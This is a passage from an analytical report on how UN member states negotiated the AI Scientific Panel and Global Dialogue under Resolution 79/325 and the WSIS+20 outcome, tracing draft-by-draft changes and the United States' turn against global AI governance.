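# What middle powers could not deliver on AI at the United Nations after the United States pulled back

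## The brokers, the US position and how the UN adopts texts

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly set up two institutions for artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess research on the technology's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. Ambassadors from Costa Rica and Spain steered the negotiation of the text that created both, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually called Resolution 79/325.

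The United States, home of most of the leading AI companies, had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI seventeen months earlier. In February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the Panel's members. Meanwhile, smaller states have done much of the UN's work on AI. What they could achieve depended a good deal on the Assembly's procedures and on how much a determined opponent can do under them.

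### How the Assembly makes a text

A text on AI can start in two ways. In the first, a government writes a draft, gathers co-sponsors and puts it to the Assembly. The United States did this in March 2024. South Korea and the Netherlands did it later that year with the first resolution on AI in the military domain, as South Korea's president recalled in a Security Council debate (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

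The other route starts with a commitment whose details member states still have to negotiate. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation from September 2024, they promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left open how either would work. The President of the Assembly then picked two ambassadors, known as co-facilitators, to lead the talks and draft the text. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process* describes their task as settling the terms of reference for both bodies and bringing a text back for adoption. Unlike a sponsor, which argues for its own draft, co-facilitators have to find one that everybody else can accept.

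The facilitators circulate a draft, hear objections and revise. When they think the text is ready, they may place it under a silence procedure, which sets a deadline and treats any delegation that has not objected by then as accepting the text. On 17 July 2025 Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, sent all missions their fourth revised draft and gave them until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 thirty-nine days after that deadline. A state that objects before the deadline "breaks silence", and the facilitators usually have to reopen the text. Breaking silence gives a state more power over wording than any other form of dissent, because the text can still be changed.

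Some texts go straight to the full Assembly, as this one did. Others first pass through one of its six main committees (the First handles disarmament, the Second economic questions) and face two decisions. If nobody asks for a vote, the chair declares the text adopted, and it counts as a consensus. Consensus requires only that no state formally objects, so *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) gives a generous reading when it presents the consensus of 26 August as a sign of broad international support. The United States let the resolution pass, but four weeks later it was denouncing global governance of AI.

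A state can let a text pass and still put its disagreement on record, normally in a short speech before or after adoption. It may enter a reservation, in which it objects to part of the text or says that it reads that part narrowly. In late 2025, for instance, the United States joined a consensus on UN cyber security talks but insisted that the new forum for them add no "exorbitant costs" to the budget, according to its *Explanation of vote*. Unlike a reservation to a treaty, a reservation to a resolution of this kind does not change a state's legal obligations, because the resolution creates none. A state can go further and dissociate itself from named passages, declaring that it does not support them at all. Neither step changes the text, but the damage comes later, because diplomats reuse phrases from old resolutions in new ones, and a state that has dissociated itself from a phrase can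 deny that it ever agreed to it.

Any member can also ask for a recorded vote, which ends the consensus and makes every government choose in public, because the UN publishes how each state voted. The objector still has no veto, since most resolutions need only more votes for than against. Questions that the UN Charter counts as important need a two-thirds majority. Abstentions do not count in either case. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft passed with the support of well under half of the UN's members.

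None of these texts legally binds a state to do anything about AI, even if it voted yes, because the Charter allows the Assembly to recommend policies to governments but not to legislate for them. The Assembly does have authority over the UN's own affairs, including creating bodies, appointing their members and setting the budget. The Panel can therefore start work even if a state votes against it, though that state can still refuse to cooperate or contribute money.

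### Who the brokers are

Three pairs of states recur in this report. Costa Rica and Spain, represented by Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, drafted Resolution 79/325. Albania and Kenya co-facilitated WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. That UN summit, held in two stages in 2003 and 2005, covered the internet and development. El Salvador and Estonia co-chair the Dialogue. The co-chairs' job was at first mostly to organize it, but the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance.

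"Middle power" is a loose label for this group. The term usually means a state that lacks the weight of the United States or China but has enough diplomatic standing to shape a negotiation. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands fit that description. Kenya has influence in East Africa and hosts one of the UN's main offices, in Nairobi. Costa Rica (roughly five million people), El Salvador (roughly six million), Albania (fewer than three million) and Estonia (about 1.4 million) are small states by any ordinary measure.

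The brokers bring acceptability and, often, an experienced ambassador. Each pair joins a European country with a member of the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, so both camps have somebody they can approach. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, had already chaired the Assembly's Fourth Committee and its Fifth, which deals with the UN budget. According to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, she also chairs the UN's new forum on cyber security for 2026 and 2027. None of the six countries has a frontier AI industry that it could offer to restrain as part of a bargain. Most also have little money to contribute, though Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting.

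### How the United States changed sides

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other states co-sponsored the text. The resolution calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law and to help developing countries share in the benefits of AI, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said she meant the resolution to complement the talks on a global digital compact, which later led to the promise of the Panel and the Dialogue. Harris (2024), in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, argued that a technology with global impact "requires global action". In December 2024, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, Kariuki, was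 still thanking Washington for its leadership on AI in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

Donald Trump returned to office the next month. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance". *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) contrasts this statement with the views of many other speakers in the debate, who wanted formal measures on military AI. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* noted the change of tone from earlier American statements.

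Kratsios promised an export program for American AI and wanted it to become the world's "gold standard", with allies building national systems on American technology. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects the speech to a July 2025 executive order on AI exports, whose stated aims include the worldwide adoption of American standards and governance models. So the administration wanted its own approach to spread, and objected to the UN as the source of common rules. The State Department took a similar position that week in a statement quoted in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The department supported cooperation on AI among "like-minded nations" with shared values, and described countering authoritarian influence as part of America's job in international bodies.

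Kratsios repeated the rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI and that the technology could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

By then Trump had also ordered a much wider withdrawal, telling federal agencies on 7 January 2026 to leave 66 international bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) described them as contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 of them as non-UN organizations and 31 as UN organizations. The 35 include the Intergovernmental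 Panel on Climate Change, which is often compared with the AI Panel, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights on the internet. The UN entries include the climate convention, the trade and development body UNCTAD and the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which houses the secretariat of the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

Several of the UN entries are offices with no membership to give up, so for UN entities withdrawal means ending participation and funding as far as the law permits. The list does not include the Panel, the Dialogue or the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency most active on AI. The Assembly is not on it either, so the United States kept its seat there and voted on the Panel five weeks later. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) says the practical effect is hard to measure, partly because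 the administration had already stopped working with some of these bodies. The list may grow, since Trump's review of other memberships was still open when he signed the order.

### The American reasons

The US objection raised most often is sovereignty. The US delegation's *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the First Committee in October, called UN control of AI "counterproductive" and said that governance must respect national sovereignty, while offering to work with individual countries. On innovation, Kratsios told the Council that broad over-regulation holds back new uses and also concentrates power, making it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny. He dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation, though many other governments give it as their reason for wanting common rules.

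Two more objections concern the UN itself. In February 2026 the US delegate Lauren Lovelace said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Republic. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US delegation also called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

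The overreach argument is hard to reconcile with the United States' own decision to bring AI to the General Assembly in 2024. A defender could answer that the 2024 text set out principles and created no new body. "Centralized control" also seems a poor description of institutions that review research and hold meetings, though it makes more sense as a worry about what they might become.

The record partly supports Washington's argument about authoritarian influence. The Second Committee passed the Russian draft of November 2026 over the objections of the United States, the European Union and Canada, which shows that Moscow can assemble a majority there on AI. But the EU and Canada, which had both welcomed the Panel in February, opposed the draft without concluding that the UN should stay out of AI.

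### Where Washington stood in late 2026

The US language hardened in the autumn. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would watch the technology through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were then on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. Kratsios was more careful in the Security Council the next day. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes his warning that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which still allows for dialogue.

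Trump returned to the subject on 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. He conceded that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management but opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). At the same summit, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for keeping the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Days later, in the Second Committee, the United States objected to the Russian draft on the narrower, more technical ground that it favored particular technologies and approaches over others.

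Washington still talks to other governments about AI. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a senior State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating with allies on "real-world harms". By the autumn, Washington had a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It rejects global rules and any steering role for the UN, but it still takes part in UN meetings on AI. It can dissociate itself from any text a broker brings forward, call a vote on it or vote no.

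### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | The Assembly adopts the US-led resolution on AI without a vote |
| 22 September 2024 | Member states promise the Panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact |
| December 2024 | The Assembly adopts its first resolution on military AI, from South Korea and the Netherlands |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 creates the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus |
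| 24 September 2025 | Kratsios rejects global governance of AI in the Security Council |
| December 2025 | WSIS+20 ends in consensus, with US dissociations |
| 7 January 2026 | Trump orders withdrawal from 66 international bodies |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against |
| July 2026 | The Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| Late November 2026 | The Second Committee approves the Russian draft on AI governance |
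| 2027 | The second Dialogue is due, with common understandings to seek |

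## Resolution 79/325: what the drafts lost between March and August 2025

In November 2024, Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the negotiation, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Governments had not yet agreed on who would choose the Panel's experts, who would staff the work, or what the Dialogue's meetings should produce.

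The two ambassadors held their first consultation with governments on 17 January 2025 and published an elements paper, a list of points for a future draft, at the end of February. A zero draft, the UN's name for a first full text, followed on 19 March. Delegations read it five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). They read the first revision (rev1) three times in late May and discussed the second (rev2) once, in June. Two more revisions followed, on 24 June and 17 July. Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77 and China throughout.

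| Text | Choice of the Panel | Secretariat | Output of the Dialogue | Review at the 82nd session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | A secretariat within the UN | Non-binding outputs | Structure "may be reviewed" |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | A secretariat drawing on three named UN bodies | Co-chairs' summary | "Shall be reviewed" |
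| Rev1, 15 May | A 20-member committee appoints 40 experts | Names the same three bodies | Summary, plus a declaration for the Assembly to adopt | Review required |
| Rev2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a closed list of 40; Assembly appoints | Support "within existing resources"; no body named | Summary, plus a chapter on AI in the Compact's review | "Shall be reviewed" |
| Rev3, 24 June | As rev2, but the list is no longer "closed"; at most two members per nationality | As rev2, plus help from an inter-agency group | Summary, plus a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance | Continuation "may be considered and decided" |
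| Rev4, 17 July | At most two per affiliation | As rev3 | Summary, plus a declaration that governments negotiate | As rev3 |
| Adopted text, 26 August | At most two per nationality or affiliation | As rev3 | Summary, plus consultations on "common understandings" | As rev3 |

The drafts became more ambitious in May and June before they weakened, and most of what they lost by August had been proposed in those two months. Compared with the zero draft of March, the adopted text has weaker clauses on the secretariat and on review, but it calls for more from the Dialogue, for which the zero draft had provided only a summary by the co-chairs.

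### Who chooses the experts

Successive drafts divided control of the Panel differently between governments and scientists. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed open nominations under a selection committee but did not settle who would sit on that committee. The zero draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced with business comments beside its paragraphs, split the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 to choose research areas and oversee every output. The Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40 to assist, with equal seats for each regional group. The ICC welcomed the smaller committee as agile enough to keep up with the technology.

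Rev1 merged the two committees into one Panel of 40 and put an Independent Appointment Committee between the Panel and governments. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), from CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital negotiations, gives the details. The Secretary-General would have named ten of the committee's 20 members, and a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the Assembly, would have elected the other ten from governments' nominees. The Plenary would also have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input, providing member states with a standing forum to monitor the scientists.

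Rev2 dropped both bodies. Under its simpler procedure, which the resolution keeps, the Secretary-General launches an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the human rights organization Global Partners Digital called rev2 a "clear regression" toward a more state-centric process. The same article reports that the Group of 77 and China also told negotiators they could not support the draft, but they wanted member states to have more say. The charge of state control seems exaggerated. Governments would have elected half of rev1's appointing committee, whereas under rev2 the Secretary-General picks the names, and governments can nominate people and then accept or reject his list.

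Later drafts added rules on who could serve. Rev3 barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. Rev4 changed "nationality" to "affiliation", which covers a shared employer, and removed a promise to give governments' nominees due consideration. The adopted text applies the two-member limit to both nationality and affiliation, and restores the promise. The United States and China can therefore supply at most four of the 40 members between them.

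### From a secretariat to secretariat support

Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would "operationalize a Secretariat" for the Panel and the Dialogue, using staff and expertise from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Rev2 removed the three names and added "within existing resources and mandate". From rev2 on, the text required the Secretary-General to facilitate "appropriate Secretariat support" rather than set up an office. Existing staff can provide that support on top of their other duties.

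CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) presents the change as allowing more flexible implementation. The change gave the Secretary-General a freer choice of staff, but it left no agency with a clear duty to do the work and no new money for whichever one took it on. Rev3 mentioned the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, through which UN bodies coordinate, but only as one source of help.

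### Paragraph 8

The versions of the resolution differed in how much governments would have had to negotiate together and how formal a result they would have had to accept or reject, but none would have obliged a state to regulate AI. From rev2 onward, paragraph 8 covered the negotiations and their result.

Rev1 had the most demanding timetable. The co-chairs were to hold informal consultations before each Dialogue in New York on a declaration on AI governance, which the Assembly would adopt. Because the Dialogue was to rotate between Geneva and New York, there would probably have been a new declaration every second year.

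Rev2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the text as it stood on 4 June, replaced the declarations with "a substantive chapter on AI governance" in the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. This was a weak obligation, because governments were already going to hold the review in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027 and would only have had to include AI in a wider discussion of digital policy.

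Three weeks later the proposal was far stronger. In rev3, which the United Nations published on 24 June, the Assembly's President was to appoint two new co-facilitators to lead negotiations on a separate resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly was to adopt before the Compact's review. Any state could have demanded a vote on it. The timing suggests that the existing co-facilitators were trying to win back the Group of 77, which had just refused rev2, though they did not give that as their reason.

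CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls the idea of a resolution a contentious point in the talks. Rev4, which the United Nations released on 17 July, kept the negotiation but lowered the status of its result. The co-facilitators of the Compact's review would lead "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration "reflecting common understandings on priority areas", which the Assembly no longer had to adopt. Companies, civil society groups and other stakeholders could endorse the declaration, and it would serve as an input to the review. Governments would still have had to agree on the wording of a formal document.

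Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández called rev4 "this final draft" when they put it under the silence procedure, but the President's office later posted a file labelled rev5 and dated 1 August. It appears with the President's letter on the final draft on the United Nations page *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). The declaration was no longer in the text when the Assembly acted.

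In the paragraph it adopted, the UN General Assembly asks the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. The result is still an input to the Compact's review. But "negotiations" have become "consultations", and the understandings no longer have to take the form of a declaration, so a short list of topics would satisfy the wording.

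The duty now rests mainly on the co-chairs, who must hold the consultations. Governments can stay away, and the paragraph contains no fallback if they fail to agree. The verb "agree" still matters because it prevents the co-chairs from simply writing a summary on their own authority, as they do for the Dialogue itself.

In their letter on rev2, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) attributed the changes to edits from member states and to their own "bridging proposals", without naming any delegation. The United States objected even to the weakened version at adoption, which shows that it had a motive to weaken the text but not that it was responsible for the changes.

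Others also had reasons to dislike a negotiated text. ICC had welcomed non-binding outcomes because they would keep the Dialogue out of arguments over wording. Global Partners Digital wanted the Dialogue to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes" because it feared governments would crowd out everyone else. Most of the pressure for a formal result came from developing countries, so the final compromise probably reflects a wider division than the United States against the rest.

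### The limits that survived

The Panel and the Dialogue may not deal with military AI. This restriction tightened over successive drafts. Rev2's preamble described the Compact as an agreement about the non-military domain, and rev3's said that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. From rev4 on, the text said that the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". Global Partners Digital had already objected to rev2's milder wording, arguing that it might exclude dual-use systems, which have civilian and military applications and can threaten human rights in either. The Panel can probably still study such a system as a civilian product, but it cannot study the system's use in military targeting, even if the evidence would be relevant.

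The Panel's output also shrank. In February the elements paper had proposed assessments "at least once per year", with "horizon scanning" and early warnings about fast-moving technologies. The zero draft still required timely outputs, "including" an annual report. The adopted text calls for "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", so an annual report now looks like the maximum rather than the minimum. The report may include thematic briefs as the Panel sees fit, but the references to speed are gone. The adopted text also drops the word "capabilities", which the zero draft had listed alongside opportunities, risks and impacts. That loss is probably harmless, since assessing the risks of an AI system requires examining what it can do.

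Rev2 introduced the term "non-prescriptive", which resembles the rule that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change applies to itself. The AI Panel can report what research has found about the reliability of safety tests, for instance, but it should not tell governments to make those tests compulsory. It reviews existing research and has no mandate to do its own, a restriction ICC had requested in its comments on the zero draft.

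The Dialogue meets for "up to two days" a year, alongside another UN meeting. UN meetings usually run for about six hours a day, which gives it about twelve hours at most. If all 193 member states spoke for three minutes each, they would use nearly ten of those hours, and the program must also fit in the Panel's report, thematic discussions and speakers from outside government. Governments can state their positions in that time, but they would have to do any serious bargaining beforehand.

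Paragraph 12 leaves the future of both bodies open. The drafts from March to early June required a review. Since rev3, the text has provided that the continuation of the terms of reference "may be considered and decided" by the Assembly during the Compact's review at its 82nd session. The Assembly can therefore renew, change or end the terms, or not take up the matter.

The resolution sets no expiry date, so it is most naturally read as letting the Panel and the Dialogue continue if the Assembly does nothing. The experts were appointed in February 2026 for three years, so their terms will outlast the session in any case. An opponent could still argue that the word "continuation" means both bodies need a new decision.

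### What Costa Rica and Spain secured

The resolution gave both institutions a legal basis inside the UN and scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in 2026, alongside an ITU summit on AI, and New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. Without the resolution, the Compact's promise could have gone unfulfilled for years.

The brokers did best on the Panel's independence. Its members serve in a personal capacity and elect their own co-chairs, whom the Secretary-General would have appointed under the zero draft. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. This was mandatory in earlier text, only encouraged in rev2, and mandatory again in rev3. Governments can question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution gives them no right to approve or amend the Panel's report. By contrast, governments can amend the climate panel's summaries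 for policymakers and approve them line by line.

Developing countries made some gains in the later drafts. Rev2 listed "capacity gaps" as a topic for the Dialogue without elaborating. Rev3 added access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing, as well as open-source software and open AI models, which Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists among the main additions. Rev3 also added a paragraph on capacity-building across the UN system.

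That paragraph lost force in July. In rev3, the work of the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute", together with UN agencies, to cooperation on capacity-building. In rev4, it "will contribute to inform and improve" such efforts. A weakening is the more convincing reading, because "shall" is normally more binding than "will" and informing an effort is a smaller task than joining in it. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), however, treats the move from "shall" to "will" as a strengthening.

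The resolution also includes human rights and "robust human oversight" of AI systems as topics for discussion. In rev1, promoting human oversight was part of the Dialogue's mandate, so the brokers again kept the wording but conceded some of what it required.

### What governments said at adoption

The catalogue record for the draft of Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lists the President of the General Assembly as the submitter. This is usual when a text results from a negotiation the President set up. Some commentary says the United States sponsored the resolution, confusing it with the resolution of March 2024.

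After the adoption on 26 August, Chan Valverde's delegation spoke for both brokers and described the text as a careful balance between different levels of ambition. The large groups joined the consensus with some complaints. Iraq, reading the Group of 77's statement (2025), warned that nobody should mistake the group's flexibility for "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". Capacity-building was the first of these priorities, and the group had also wanted meaningful participation in nominations, "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework.

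Iran was blunter about what developing countries had not obtained. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), Iran's delegate regretted that negotiators had "largely disregarded" the group's main requests. He listed a plenary mechanism for governments to engage with the Panel, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for developing countries. Rev1 had included the plenary and something close to the biennial outcome.

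Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said that the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the EU was "not entirely satisfied with the final text". The EU's priorities had been the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to participants beyond governments. It got most of what it wanted on independence. The text also keeps a plenary for all stakeholders, but governments hold the consultations on common understandings, with contributions from others. Britain said that the limit of two Panel members per nationality created no "country slots", and regretted that states had to adopt the text without full clarity on its cost.

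Russia praised the co-facilitators and stressed that the text was limited to non-military AI. It argued that existing forums, above all the expert group on autonomous weapons, already covered the main military questions. China welcomed both bodies and wanted them to start work early. Argentina let the text pass but dissociated itself from all of it, as it had from the Compact.

The US delegate also spoke. In the transcript, the delegate thanks Costa Rica and Spain for "so ably steering this text to consensus", then rejects attempts by global bodies to assert "undue influence over AI governance". Kratsios took the same position to the Security Council four weeks later, in stronger words. The UN's press summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports American remarks only on a separate text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet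 states.

The delegate also dissociated the United States from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals in paragraph 4 and to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3. The United States considered the agreed understandings called for in paragraph 8 unnecessary, and incompatible with keeping the Dialogue a place for "open and frank discussions", but it did not dissociate itself from that paragraph.

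## The WSIS+20 review of December 2025: consensus with US dissociations

Less than four months after it let Resolution 79/325 pass, the United States also let a much longer text on digital policy pass, but this time it dissociated itself from far more of the wording. The text, Resolution 80/173, is the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). It came out of WSIS+20, which Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya co-facilitated. Its section on AI takes up only four of 127 paragraphs, but they gave the Assembly an early chance to endorse the Panel and the Dialogue. Several other paragraphs refer to the Global Digital Compact.

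The brokers had to finish by the end of 2025, when the mandate of the Internet Governance Forum was due to expire. The Forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy without negotiating a text. Digital Watch's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* (2025) dates the zero draft to August and the first revision to 7 November. The co-facilitators issued three more revisions between 3 and 13 December, and the Assembly adopted the outcome on 17 December.

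### What Washington asked for in October

On 21 October, four weeks after Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, the United States proposed edits to the zero draft. It put square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute, around four whole sections, on the digital economy, social and economic development, the environment and data governance. It also "reserved" on every paragraph about AI or internet governance, including the one that would make the Forum permanent, withholding its agreement for the time being.

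The US delegation also suggested softer wording in the AI section. The zero draft reaffirmed the Compact's approach to international governance of AI and welcomed the work under way to set up the Panel and the Dialogue. Washington proposed to "recall" the approach and "acknowledge" the work. It also proposed describing AI's expected impacts on society as "beneficial", a word the draft had not used there. The delegation reserved its position on two programs that the draft requested from the Secretary-General, one to build AI research expertise in developing countries and one to offer fellowships to government officials. By both editing a paragraph and reserving its position on it, a delegation can improve the wording without committing to accept the result.

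The United States proposed similar edits to the language on the Compact. It wanted the preamble to recall the Compact rather than reaffirm it, and a later paragraph to incorporate the Compact's relevant commitments into the older WSIS framework. The Compact would have stayed in the text, though probably with less standing of its own.

Other edits reflected the administration's domestic politics. The delegation replaced "sustainable development" with "responsible development" in several places, and "a gender perspective" with "the perspective of women and girls". In a paragraph on harmful information online, it replaced references to misinformation and the manipulation of information with references to fraud and exploitation.

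### What changed in the drafts

By early December the US edits had made little difference to the passages on AI. Rev2, the UN General Assembly draft of 3 December, still reaffirmed the Compact and welcomed the Panel. Most of the changes came in the next ten days.

| Subject | US edits, 21 October | Rev2, 3 December | Rev3, 11 December | Rev4, 13 December, and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Compact in the preamble | "Recalling" instead of "Reaffirming" | "Reaffirming" | Not named | Not named |
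| The Compact's approach to AI governance | "Recall" instead of "reaffirm" | "Reaffirm" | "Reaffirm" | "Note" |
| Work to set up the Panel | "Acknowledge" instead of "welcome" | "Welcome" | "Welcome" | "Note" |
| AI fellowships | Reserved | "Request" two | "Encourage" one, for research | "Call upon" UN agencies to address gaps through one, for officials |
| Human rights treaties | A general phrase instead of a list | Lists six | General phrase | General phrase |

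Rev3, the UN General Assembly draft of 11 December, removed the Compact's name from the preamble, which instead welcomed the holding of the 2024 summit where governments had adopted it. It also removed the references to the Compact from four numbered paragraphs. Rev4 followed two days later and replaced "reaffirm" and "welcome" with "note" in the passages on the Compact's approach to AI and on the Panel.

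In UN usage "note" is neutral, while "recall" and "acknowledge", which the United States suggested in October, are slightly more positive. The final text therefore gives the Panel and the Compact's approach to AI less support than the American wording would have.

The drafts do not show who asked for the change, and the United States was not the only government that disliked the Compact. The best evidence of American influence is in the paragraph on the Panel, which notes the work to establish the Panel and then continues "We also welcome" the Dialogue. The "also" is left over from an earlier version that welcomed both. Four days after rev4, the US delegate objected to references to the Panel but did not mention the Dialogue.

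The Compact still appears in ten numbered paragraphs of the adopted text, down from fourteen in rev2. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-Level Meeting on WSIS+20* describes the outcome as rooted in, among other processes, the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is an annex. That description seems to overstate the link, since the preamble welcomes only the summit that produced the Pact.

Some smaller American requests succeeded more clearly. Rev2 listed six human rights treaties, four of which the United States has not ratified. From rev3 on, the text refers to "other relevant human rights treaties", which is close to the US wording, although Saudi Arabia also had an interest in avoiding treaties it had not joined. "Cyberattacks" became "malicious cyber activities", as the United States had proposed. The paragraph on jobs also moved toward the US alternative. The zero draft mentioned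 the displacement of professional, clerical and manual work. The adopted text says AI and automation are expected to "reshape the labour market", displacing some roles and creating others.

Washington mostly lost on its larger requests. All six sections that it had bracketed or reserved on are in the adopted text, and the section on the digital economy still calls for efforts to tackle "concentrations of technological capacity and market power". The references to sustainable development and a gender perspective also stayed. Governments still promise to cooperate against misinformation, disinformation and hate speech, but a separate paragraph on online harms no longer lists misinformation and disinformation, as it did as late as rev4.

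### The American statement of 17 December

Shortly before the Assembly acted, the US delegate said, "Although we did not call a vote, the United States has reservations," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). The delegate's first and most serious concern was that international organizations might legitimize international governance of the internet. As part of that concern, the delegate opposed references to the Compact, the 2024 summit and the Panel. The delegate also argued that governments would not spread AI's benefits "through more bureaucracy", and gave the fellowship and research program as an example.

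Most of the remaining objections had little to do with AI. The delegate said references to disinformation, misinformation and hate speech raised concerns about free expression, and complained of "divisive social themes" such as climate change, gender and the right to development. The delegate also defended economic sanctions and narrowly interpreted a phrase about countries and territories under foreign occupation.

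The delegate then dissociated the United States from "any language" in the document that was "contrary to the positions outlined above", without giving paragraph numbers, so Washington can decide later what the dissociation covers. It clearly covers the reference to the Panel, and it seems to cover the fellowship, which the delegate criticized. It is less clear whether it covers the permanent Forum. The United States had entered a reservation on the Forum in October, but in December the delegate did not mention it and strongly supported "a multi-stakeholder model", in which companies, engineers and civil society run the internet together with governments.

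That model may explain why Washington did not call a vote, though its delegate gave no reason. The resolution says that internet governance must remain global and multi-stakeholder, a position the United States has long defended against governments that want states to have more control. American industry valued it too, and the technology trade association CCIA (2025) welcomed the outcome's commitments on internet governance the same day. Calling a vote could have put that wording at risk by encouraging other unhappy delegations to demand votes on paragraphs they disliked. The United States would also almost certainly have lost the vote.

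The United States stayed in the WSIS+20 negotiation and let the result pass. But that autumn in the Third Committee, which handles social questions and human rights, it refused to negotiate a long list of resolutions and voted against them, according to the US Mission to the United Nations' *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (2025), issued two days after the WSIS outcome.

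### Objections from other governments

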